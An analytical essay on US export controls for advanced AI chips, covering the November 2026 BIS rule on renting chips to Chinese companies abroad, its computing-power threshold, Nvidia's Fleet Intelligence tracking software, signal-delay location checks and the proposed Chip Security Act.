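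These buyers had little choice, since BIS usually refused licenses for sales to them. The CNAS warning is about companies that can still buy American parts but decide that the legal trouble isn't worth it. This has happened with commercial satellites. After Congress put them under arms-export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites free of the American parts that the rules covered. Congress loosened the restrictions in 2013.

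AI chips are harder to replace than satellite parts. To avoid the controls, a manufacturer would have to replace American tools and software as well as American parts, because of the foreign direct product rule. Gulf buyers kept negotiating for Nvidia's chips even when the deals included large investments in the United States, which suggests that they had no equally good alternative.

This could change as Huawei's chips improve. On the day BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it warned industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, and named Huawei's. The warning indicates that officials were concerned about Chinese competition, but it doesn't show that customers had switched to Chinese chips. The Diffusion Rule's caps never took effect, so Microsoft's prediction that middle-group countries would turn to China was never tested.

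### What made the controls grow

BIS gave a reason each time it widened the controls, and the reasons mostly concern evasion.

| Change | Reason BIS gave | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| New chip limits, October 2023 | Uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training | Closing a loophole |
| 43 more countries, October 2023 | Chinese companies were buying through foreign subsidiaries | Diversion |
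| Worldwide license, January 2025 | Chips could reach China through any country, and leading clusters were growing | Diversion and keeping a lead |
| Control on model weights, January 2025 | The next generation of models would be more dangerous, and weights are easy to copy | New capabilities |
| Five more countries, November 2026 | Risk of diversion | Diversion |
| Rented chips, November 2026 | Data centers abroad let Chinese companies get around the limits on shipments | Closing a loophole |

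Politics has both widened and narrowed the controls, though the official reasons leave it out. Protests from companies and allies helped end the Diffusion Rule. Eighteen months later, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The risk from rented chips existed before that month.

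The table does not account for falling hardware needs. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS mentioned better algorithms only to explain why closed models were ahead of published ones. It also wrote that controls on models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would be ineffective because such models were already available worldwide. Once a capability had spread, BIS gave up on controlling it and turned to the next one.

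BIS was also trying to keep a lead when it set the allowances for approved national operators. It set them about a year behind the clusters that it expected the most advanced models to need, so they grew eightfold in two years. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri's fourth premise implies that such allowances should shrink, but only on the assumption that the government is trying to deny a fixed capability.

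Denying access to a given capability would have required a much harsher rule. If the computation needed for that capability falls by two-thirds each year, BIS would have had to cut the small-order limit from 1,700 H100s to about 190 within two years. The Polish university would then have needed a license for its 400 chips.

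## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could usually rent one in another country. Export law covers items that cross a border or pass to a new user. A rented chip stays in a data center in Malaysia or Japan, and the customer in Beijing only sends data and receives results.

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that its regulations do not cover computing power supplied through a grid or cloud, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also decided that a company was not exporting a program if it let foreigners use the program on its American server but not download it. Because of these opinions, cloud companies did not have to seek licenses for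 ordinary foreign customers, and the later limits on chip exports did not restrict foreigners' remote use of chips.

Chinese companies made heavy use of this gap. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the disputed chip count, sold them remote access. Such rentals were generally legal under the old opinions, but the government may now see some of them differently. Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments.

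### Buying and renting before the rule

The law treated buying chips and renting them differently. Since 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a license to buy advanced AI chips, even through a subsidiary in another country. After the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, some companies were unsure whether this requirement still applied. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes the guidance BIS issued on May 31, 2026, confirming that it did, wherever the subsidiary was located. A Chinese company's Singapore branch therefore needed a license to buy a single server of H100s, but it could rent 10,000 H100s from an independent firm in Singapore without one.

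The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would amend the 2018 export control act to let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network.

BIS based its November rule on the existing act instead. The rule restricts the supply of chips to data centers that rent to Chinese companies. According to Wiley's summary, it narrows the old opinions without entirely overturning them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is a simplification.

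### When a supplier needs a license

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, if the supplier has "knowledge" that they are for a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to a company that is based in Macau or Country Group D:5 or whose ultimate parent is. A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP, counting all the chips together. As in other end-use rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the chips will be used this way.

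Suppose a Japanese company buys 5,000 H100s to serve Japanese banks. Japan is not on the list of risky destinations and the customers are not Chinese, so the seller needs no license. A year later, the company agrees to rent 1,000 of the chips to Baidu. The chips stay in Japan, but US export law counts a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, so the Japanese company must get a license before it starts the service. Morrison Foerster says the requirement applies even to someone who wasn't involved in the original sale, such as a later owner of the data center.

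Many foreign-made goods fall outside US export law if only a small share of their value is American. The November 2026 rule makes no such allowance, so a covered American chip remains covered inside a foreign-made server.

| How a Chinese company gets computing power | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Buys H100s for use in China | License required | License required |
| Buys H100s through a subsidiary in Japan | License required | License required |
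| Rents 1,000 H100s from a Japanese operator | No license | License required |
| Rents 500 H100s from a Malaysian operator | No license | No license for the rental, but usually one for the operator's purchase of the chips |
| Rents H100s located in the United States | No license | Apparently still none |

The last row follows from the rule's legal basis, which covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. An American cloud company that buys chips in Texas and installs them in Virginia does none of these, so the rule does not appear to apply if the company rents the chips to a Chinese customer. A law that directly covered remote access could close this gap.

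BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on many purchases. If a Chinese company's foreign branch applies to buy Nvidia's newest chips, BIS presumes denial, but it doesn't if the branch applies to rent the same chips in the same city.

### Linked data centers

The rule also adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", so that an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one customer's chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. They need not be close together. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

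This test is harder to apply when the customer splits its work among several providers. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies. None of the five would exceed the limit, and they might not know about each other. The limit would still hinder the developer from training one large model, because the links between sites would be too slow. It would do much less to hinder the developer from running a finished model, since each site could hold its own copies and serve its own users.

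It is also unclear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. If two customers rent 500 H100s each, neither exceeds the limit, but together they do. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of a single data center or linked group, which suggests adding the customers' chips together. The firm calls the threshold and how to add up the chips key issues for companies to raise in comments on the rule.

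### The deadline for existing services

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions".

That is an unusual threat, and the legal basis may explain it. An operator that continues an old service has not received a new chip or changed how it uses its existing ones, so it is harder to identify a new transfer that needs a license. BIS can still deny the operator more chips, which would matter a great deal to a company that plans to expand but very little to a shell company that plans to run only one data center.

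The deadline is also short for export licensing. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, and many companies reported waiting far longer, so an operator could apply promptly and still have no answer by February.

### Licenses for five more countries

The rule separately requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is. A hospital group in Kuala Lumpur that wants 16 H100s for its own research needs a license even if it has never dealt with China. The end-use control, by contrast, applies only when a supplier knows about a Chinese customer.

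Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, they must file monthly reports to qualify, but Morrison Foerster assigns the reporting to whoever exports or transfers the chips. Either way, the government receives regular information about these shipments in return for a narrower restriction. The exemption also gives American cloud companies in Malaysia an advantage over Malaysian ones, though they are still subject to the limit on computing power for Chinese customers.

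The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export controls. BIS has few investigators in Southeast Asia, so it needs help from governments there. The threats give those governments a reason to help.

The November rule also affects chips that companies design themselves and pay a manufacturer to make. BIS had already told manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless the designer was approved or other evidence showed they were not. The rule leaves designers in the newly restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Without this change, a Chinese company could respond to the limits on buying and renting by setting up a design firm in Singapore and ordering its own chips from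 Taiwan.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

These chips would fit in about 95 ordinary servers. Based on the ratio of chips to electricity in the Super Micro case, they would need roughly one megawatt, a tiny fraction of what a large data center uses. The limit is less than half of what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let one small buyer purchase each year.

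With newer chips, the number is smaller. Going by Nvidia's specifications, each chip in a GB300 system can perform about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 60,000. The limit is then

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300 chips.

Nvidia sells these in racks of 72. An operator could rent two full racks to Chinese customers without a license, but not three.

The 200 GB300s and 758 H100s have equal TPP, but the GB300s are less useful for training. TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest score, and for the GB300 that is 4 bits, a precision that companies use mainly to run finished models. At 16 bits, 200 GB300s have about two-thirds of the processing speed of 758 H100s. A developer that trains at 16 or 8 bits therefore gets less from the same legal allowance if it rents GB300s instead of H100s.

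The limit doesn't apply to some weaker chips, because the control covers only chips and computers in the main AI entries, 3A090 and 4A090. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside these entries, so a data center could rent thousands of H20s to a Chinese company without reaching the limit. The H20s could be a useful alternative for running models.

### How long the limit will hold

The earlier example of a training run, about the size of GPT-4's, needed roughly 6,400 H100s for 90 days. That is about 8.5 times the new limit. If better methods cut the number of operations to a third each year, the run will fit under the limit after

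ln(8.5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 1.9 years.

Faster chips do not shorten this time, because BIS set the limit in computing power rather than number of chips. The time depends mainly on how quickly algorithms improve.

| Assumption | Years until the run fits under the limit |
|---|---|
| Threefold saving a year, 90 days, 40% utilization, H100s | 1.9 |
| The same, but with 180 days of training | 1.3 |
| The same, but with 20% utilization | 2.6 |
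| The same, but with GB300s training at 16 bits | 2.3 |
| A saving of 1.57-fold a year (Patel and Han) | 4.7 |
| A saving of 2.1-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.9 |
| A saving of tenfold a year (Epoch AI's best guess) | 0.9 |

The limit applies to how much computing power a customer has at one time, so a customer could also make up for having fewer chips by renting them for longer. A company that rented 758 H100s today and used today's methods could finish the same run in about 25 months, assuming no limit on how long it could keep the chips.

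Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. The same training would take about 153 days on 758 H100s, which have the same processing speed. A Chinese company could therefore have trained one of the best models of 2024 within the limit that BIS adopted in 2026, though in five months instead of two. These figures exclude the earlier experiments.

This does not mean that a Chinese company could train a leading 2026 model on 758 H100s. A run ten times as large as the example would fit under the limit about two years later, and the leading developers will have more capable models by then. A fixed limit becomes a weaker barrier to any particular capability each year, but it still keeps renters far below the scale of American developers. BIS therefore needs to keep lowering the limit only if it wants to deny renters a particular capability.

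### A drug company and a weapons project

Whether the new limit applies depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses. With one exception, what the customer does with that power does not matter.

A drug company in Shanghai might want to rent 1,000 H100s in Norway to search for new antibiotics. Those chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is above the limit, so the Norwegian operator would need a license. BIS can consider the company's work when it reviews the application and may well approve it. But the operator would have to apply and wait, and it may decide one customer isn't worth the trouble. The drug company could instead stay under the limit by renting 750 chips, though the search would take a third longer. It could also split the order between two unconnected data centers, because researchers can test many molecules separately.

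Now suppose a contractor in Xi'an rents 500 H100s from the same operator to train a model for missile design. The chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the new limit does not apply. In 90 days, at 40% utilization, they could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than it took to train AlphaFold. Specialized models often need much less computation than general ones, so a limit this high would not hinder many weapons projects.

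Older rules forbid this rental if the supplier knows its purpose. In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier may need a license if it knows that a cloud company will use the chips, in any quantity, to train models for Chinese weapons programs or military intelligence. But the contractor will probably describe itself as an engineering software company. The November rule gives the operator a new reason to ask who owns the contractor, but it doesn't give the operator a new way to find out what the contractor is training.

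BIS answers this objection by saying that the rule prevents access at a level of computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". (BIS now writes SI, for "super intelligence", instead of AI.) It argues that such models could support more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. On this view, a powerful general model is dangerous in Chinese hands even if an honest company trained it, because the military could use it later. Volume is then a reasonable thing to measure, restricting the Shanghai drug company is a side effect, and other rules have to deal with the missile contractor.

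The exception fits this reasoning less well. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose products or videos for their users, because it does not consider them an equal threat to national security. That spares some harmless businesses. But ByteDance and Alibaba, which are among the largest users of recommender systems, are also among China's leading AI developers, and they can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training language models. To apply the exemption correctly, an operator needs to know what its customer is doing, which a limit based on volume was supposed to make unnecessary.

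### What an operator can check

BIS requires data centers, chip manufacturers and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect owners. In January, BIS had already imposed a similar duty on Chinese buyers of H200s, who must screen their remote users. The new rule extends such duties to operators in countries where they previously had few.

An operator knows more about a renter than a chip seller knows about a buyer. It can count the chips a customer is using, see who pays and keep records of when the customer logs in. If something looks wrong, it can cut off access immediately, whereas nobody can switch off a server after smugglers have taken it to Shanghai. The CNAS argument about lost chips applies less well to renting because the operator always knows where its own chips are.

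That advantage depends on the operator being honest. BIS can't directly see a foreign company's customer accounts, so a dishonest operator can rent out 5,000 chips while reporting 700. An honest operator can also be deceived. A Chinese company can hide behind a shell company in Dubai, as smugglers do, without needing a warehouse or a shipping agent. The headquarters test also leaves room for companies to relocate legally. If a startup really moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, the operator may have to decide whether Chinese shareholders or directors still control it.

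The rule also risks moving Chinese developers to places where officials can see less. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm, expects Chinese laboratories to train more models at home and run them abroad. That would be consistent with the rule's limit, which is easier to avoid when running models than when training them. If the laboratories trained at home on smuggled chips, the United States would have given up a form of access that a cooperative operator could monitor and end.

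### The cost in Southeast Asia

In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) argues that Southeast Asia's data-center boom depends heavily on China, because Chinese companies dominate the region's market for rented AI chips. She also writes that the limit is so low that it covers almost any AI data center. The conversion of the limit into three GB300 racks supports this claim, at least for data centers with Chinese customers. The end-use control doesn't apply to data centers without Chinese customers, but in the five listed countries they still need a license for their chips unless they qualify as American.

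*No Red Flags*, a December SemiAnalysis article, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Banks reportedly put related loans on hold, and Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. BIS did allow some shipments already on their way to finish by December 21.

The $12.58 billion shows that lenders and suppliers reacted before BIS had punished anyone. It doesn't measure harm to innocent buyers, because some of the business was presumably with the Chinese companies that BIS wanted to stop, and a delayed project may resume once the operator has a license. The figure also covers only about two weeks, when many companies were still working out what the rule meant.

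BIS added to the uncertainty by issuing the 132-page rule before asking for comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule is already in force. BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

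Supporters think the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the end of a loophole that China had used "for years" and predicted that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Some lawmakers want to go further. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that they are trying to add several export control measures to the annual defense bill.

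Meanwhile, data center operators in Asia are looking for new customers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that rental prices for the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, have fallen. It quotes the head of Liquid Compute, a computing broker, who says Asian data centers are "trying to broker it into the US". If they succeed, American companies will use chips that Chinese companies might have rented. That would help the United States keep its lead, partly at the expense of Southeast Asian operators who broke no rule when they bought the chips.

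## Tracking chips after export

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did, regretfully, believe smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, software that reports on chips after their sale. If such software works, it weakens the CNAS paper's premise that neither the seller nor the government can reliably locate an exported chip.

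The requirement applies to "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after shipment, to apply BIS's new rule on rented chips worldwide, and to appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to both the board and Huang. Earlier in November, Nvidia had reportedly ordered foreign cloud companies to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg saw the new program as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

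### What the software reports

An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's technical introduction to the service, the agent reports to the company's cloud on power use, temperature, how busy the chips are, and faults in their memory and links. The agent only reads data and cannot change a server's settings. Nvidia publishes the agent's code so that customers can check what it collects.

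On the newest chips, the software also performs attestation, which checks that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its built-in software. The chip measures its built-in software and signs the result with a digital key, and Nvidia's servers compare the result with expected values. The check runs daily or on request. Attestation could have exposed the replica servers that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants showed to inspectors, because a non-working replica cannot produce a signed result.

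Attestation identifies a chip but doesn't locate it. Nvidia's manuals describe a weaker method of locating chips, in which operators sort their machines into "compute zones", such as one for each site. According to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging*, the agent takes the zone from settings the operator controls, and the service lets users edit the zone's GPS coordinates. A location entered this way is only a claim by the owner, like the statements buyers supply for a license application.

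Press reports also describe an independent check. *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* says that Nvidia planned an optional feature that compares a chip's reply time with an expected value. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorized sites. Nvidia's technical introduction doesn't mention such a check. A delay check would give BIS some evidence that doesn't come from the owner, but if neoclouds only have to label their sites, BIS gets the same information it already has on paper in a more convenient form.

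The measurements go to Nvidia, and the operator can view them and download reports. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify their products "for BIS audits", which suggests that officials see the records only during audits.

Even so, the data could change Nvidia's legal position, because BIS's end-use rules depend on what an exporter knows. If a Malaysian customer's 2,000 servers all stopped reporting and the customer then ordered 2,000 more, Nvidia would struggle to claim that it saw nothing suspicious about the second order.

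### Chips and owners it leaves out

Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-center GPUs, by Nvidia's count. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The number should rise as neoclouds comply, but several kinds of owner fall outside the requirement:

- American cloud companies, apparently including their data centers abroad
- universities, banks, governments and other organizations that run their own chips
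- distributors and shell companies that never present themselves as cloud providers

Smugglers are most likely to be in the last group. For example, nothing suggests that the shell company in the Malaysian case offered cloud services.

Fleet Intelligence supports only Nvidia's data-center chips from the Hopper generation onward, which leaves out the A100, gaming cards, and every AMD chip. Attestation, which confirms that the data come from a genuine, unaltered chip, works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. On the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips, the software can report temperature and workload, but without attestation.

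A server in a crate sends no data, so Fleet Intelligence could not have helped explain the unopened servers at Megaspeed's Malaysian site. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that the original version might do little against smugglers because installation was optional. Neoclouds must now install it, but tracking still depends on the owner installing the agent and keeping it connected.

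### Locating a chip by signal delay

A delay check works by sending a chip a message and timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds,

distance from the server ≤ 150 × t kilometers.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,970 km away, and the nearest point on the Chinese mainland, at the southern end of Guangdong province, is about 2,200 km away. A chip on Hainan would need at least 1,970 ÷ 150 ≈ 13.1 milliseconds to reply, and a chip in Guangdong at least 14.7.

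| Round trip to Singapore | Greatest possible distance | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | The chip is in Singapore or a nearby part of Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 8 ms | 1,200 km | The chip is in the region, and not on Hainan or the mainland |
| 13 ms | 1,950 km | The chip is just too close to be on Hainan or the mainland |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | The chip could be in Malaysia or in Shanghai |

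Real signals are slower than this. Light in a glass fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and equipment along the way adds delay. A chip that replies in 8 milliseconds is therefore probably much closer than 1,200 km. But officials should still use the speed of light in a vacuum to calculate the limit, so that it holds whatever route the signal took.

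A slow reply to a delay check doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because a busy network, a damaged cable or a detour through another country can lengthen the reply time from 8 milliseconds to 30. Officials then have to try again, use a closer server or send someone to look. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby only if it came from that chip, which is a reason to combine delay checks with attestation.

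The method suits Singapore and Malaysia because they are far from China. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server in less than 0.9 milliseconds to rule out a location in China, and ordinary network delays alone could take that long. The method would work no better for detecting whether H200s from the Hong Kong stockpile had moved across the border to Shenzhen.

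Repeated checks would have a large advantage over inspections because someone could soon notice if a chip that normally reports every day went missing. In the Super Micro case, the authorities lost track of some servers for at least three months. Deciding which missed reports to investigate would be hard. If 1% of 100,000 chips were offline on a given day because of repairs or power cuts, 1,000 chips would fail to report, and nearly all of them would be where they belonged. Officials would do better to look for chips that fail to report for a long time, or for whole groups that stop reporting at the same time.

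### Where a chip is, who uses it and for what

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, which the controls also try to regulate. In the earlier Hangzhou example, a perfect location check would keep showing the chips in Hangzhou while the military contractor used them. A chip in Malaysia that serves a customer in Beijing will also pass every location check.

Engineers have proposed other mechanisms that measure or limit what chips do. They answer different questions, and most are still designs.

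| Mechanism | Where is the chip? | Who is using it? | For what? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-delay check | Within a radius, if the reply is fast | No | No | Nvidia has reportedly built one into its software |
| Metering | No | No | It shows how much computation, and may hint at the type | Ordinary usage figures exist; versions that resist a dishonest owner are designs |
| Limit on linking chips | No | No | It hinders large training runs by anyone | Design |
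| Renewable operating license | Only if the issuer checks before renewing | Only if the issuer checks before renewing | Only if the issuer checks before renewing | Design for AI chips; some makers have sold licenses that unlock features of other processors |

Metering means that a chip keeps a reliable record of its work. Fleet Intelligence already reports how busy each chip is, which can help distinguish months of steady training from the uneven demand of a chatbot's users. But the figures would look much the same for a model that designs antibiotics as for one that designs missiles. Metering is better suited to rules about the amount of computing. It could help an auditor check whether a data center had kept a Chinese customer under BIS's limit on rented computing power, if the operator honestly recorded which customer used which chips.

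A limit on linking would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of others. The training run in the earlier example needed 6,400 H100s for 90 days, so a group of 64 would need about 25 years. The limit would work without anyone knowing who owned the chips or where they were. But 64 H100s have 5,120 gigabytes of memory, so they could still hold a finished model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The limit would also weaken over time. If better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, a single group could finish the run in 90 days after about four years. DeepSeek worked around the H800's slow links, so a limit would also have to be much stricter than the one in the 2022 rule.

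A chip with a renewable operating license would work at full speed only for a set time or amount of computation before needing a new digital license. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposes such licenses and suggests that the manufacturer or a regulator could issue them. They would discourage owners from cutting off contact, because the chips would eventually stop working properly. At the speed assumed earlier, the 2,400 H100s from the Malaysian case would need about four months for a training run at the EU's threshold, so a 90-day license would expire before they finished. A year later, with the threefold improvement in methods, training an equally capable model would take about 40 days, so a 90-day license would no longer expire in time to interrupt it.

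The license gives the issuer a regular opportunity to ask about the user and a way to act on the answer, but it doesn't itself provide any information about the user. To find out that the Hangzhou company has a military customer, BIS would still need the operator's records, an informant or an inspection.

### BIS's request for ideas and the Chip Security Act

When BIS revised its chip limits in October 2023, it asked companies and researchers for technical ways to stop people from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train models "with capabilities of concern", and said it might exempt chips that had such protections. This would have directly addressed the CNAS complaint about blanket rules, because the restriction would have applied in the data center, and only to the dangerous use. But the exemptions in BIS's November 2026 rule still depend on where a buyer has its headquarters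 and what kind of software it runs, not on any security feature in the chip.

Congress has focused on chips' location. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

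The act's definition is broad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals among the options, and signals are the strictest. The Commerce Department would choose which to require. If it chose company statements, the act would add little to existing practice, and a dishonest owner could meet the requirement with a false report.

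Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that the bill describes on-site audits only as "periodic". Owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare, so she wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The Super Micro allegations support her argument, since filling warehouses with replica servers takes time.

The chip industry disputes whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia and AMD, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about his account. According to Newsroom America's *Media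 Monitor* (2026), the company had also declined to tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. Nvidia's decision to require the software shows that it considers routine reporting practical, but is weaker evidence about whether a determined owner could defeat a location signal.

By July 2026 lawmakers were adding the bill and two other export control measures to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package on December 3. Negotiators released a text on December 8 that includes all three measures, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). On December 9 the defense bill still needed votes in both chambers, but Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt new export controls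 within days. If the final act keeps the one-year deadline, the requirement may not apply until late 2027.

### Objections and replies

A hacker or hostile government could exploit any feature that lets an outsider disable a chip. When Nvidia introduced its monitoring software in December 2025, it stressed that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Defenders of location checks can argue that a chip that only answers a message gives nobody the power to shut it down, but operating licenses are designed to stop chips if they aren't renewed. *Secure, Governable Chips* argues that licenses would not need secret monitoring or insecure backdoors, but a bank or hospital would still depend on the issuer to renew them on time.

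A location check needs only the chip's identity and a reply time, so it raises fewer privacy concerns than Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which collects much more. The software doesn't need a customer's text or models, but usage and power figures can reveal how large a company is, when it is training and how much spare capacity it has. A cloud company may not want its supplier to know these things, let alone a foreign government. BIS could reduce this concern by asking only for location results and leaving the rest of the data with the operator.

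Foreign buyers may distrust the chips anyway. Chinese authorities have accused Nvidia of building in backdoors and spyware, which the company denies. Beijing also objected to the three bills in July, as *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf matter more here, because tracking would mainly apply to chips they can legally buy. The agent's public code should reassure some of them. But Nvidia called its software optional in December 2025 and made it compulsory for one group of customers less than a year later, so other buyers could reasonably expect it to become compulsory for them too. If Huawei's chips become good enough, the company could advertise that they have no American tracking.

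Tampering is the most serious technical obstacle to tracking. An owner has the chip in its own building and can work on it unobserved for years. Software locks on Nvidia's products have failed before. In 2021 the company limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then a few weeks later mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit. Hardware protections are harder to remove, but a well-funded state laboratory might still defeat them.

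Imperfect protection is still useful, however, because a smuggler who has to alter thousands of expensive chips, and may ruin some of them, earns less than one who only has to relabel crates. The security needed depends on the chips' owner. Software may be enough for a Norwegian cloud company that wants to keep doing business with Nvidia, but a government-backed front company calls for stronger protection. Officials may not know in advance which kind of buyer they have.

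No mechanism will do much about chips already smuggled into China, since their owners have no reason to install tracking software. Supporters can reply that new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. That reply is stronger if the aim is to keep a lead over China than if it is to deny China a particular capability.

### Whether tracking would narrow the controls

Advocates present tracking as a way to sell more chips safely. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). The firms acknowledged that they would profit from the anti-smuggling bill they support.

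International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, has customers there who had passed background checks but now face what its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, calls "an entirely new layer of compliance". He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software if that helped its customers get approval. Nvidia did not promise this in its announcement, nor did BIS in its November rule. For now, a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur has to run the software and still needs a license for its chips.

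BIS has a good case for dropping the license requirement for buyers in Southeast Asia whose chips pass frequent delay checks and who agree to surprise inspections. It requires licenses there because of diversion, the risk that location checks address best. Its few officers in the region could then concentrate on buyers who refuse these terms and chips that stop responding. BIS would have to keep the limit on renting to Chinese companies, because location checks don't identify the customer.

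Tracking would help enforce a ban on chip sales to China, but it would not give the ban's supporters a reason to narrow it, because they don't want China to have the chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the defense bill containing the Chip Security Act also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That ban would apply even to an honest Chinese company whose chips reported their location every day.
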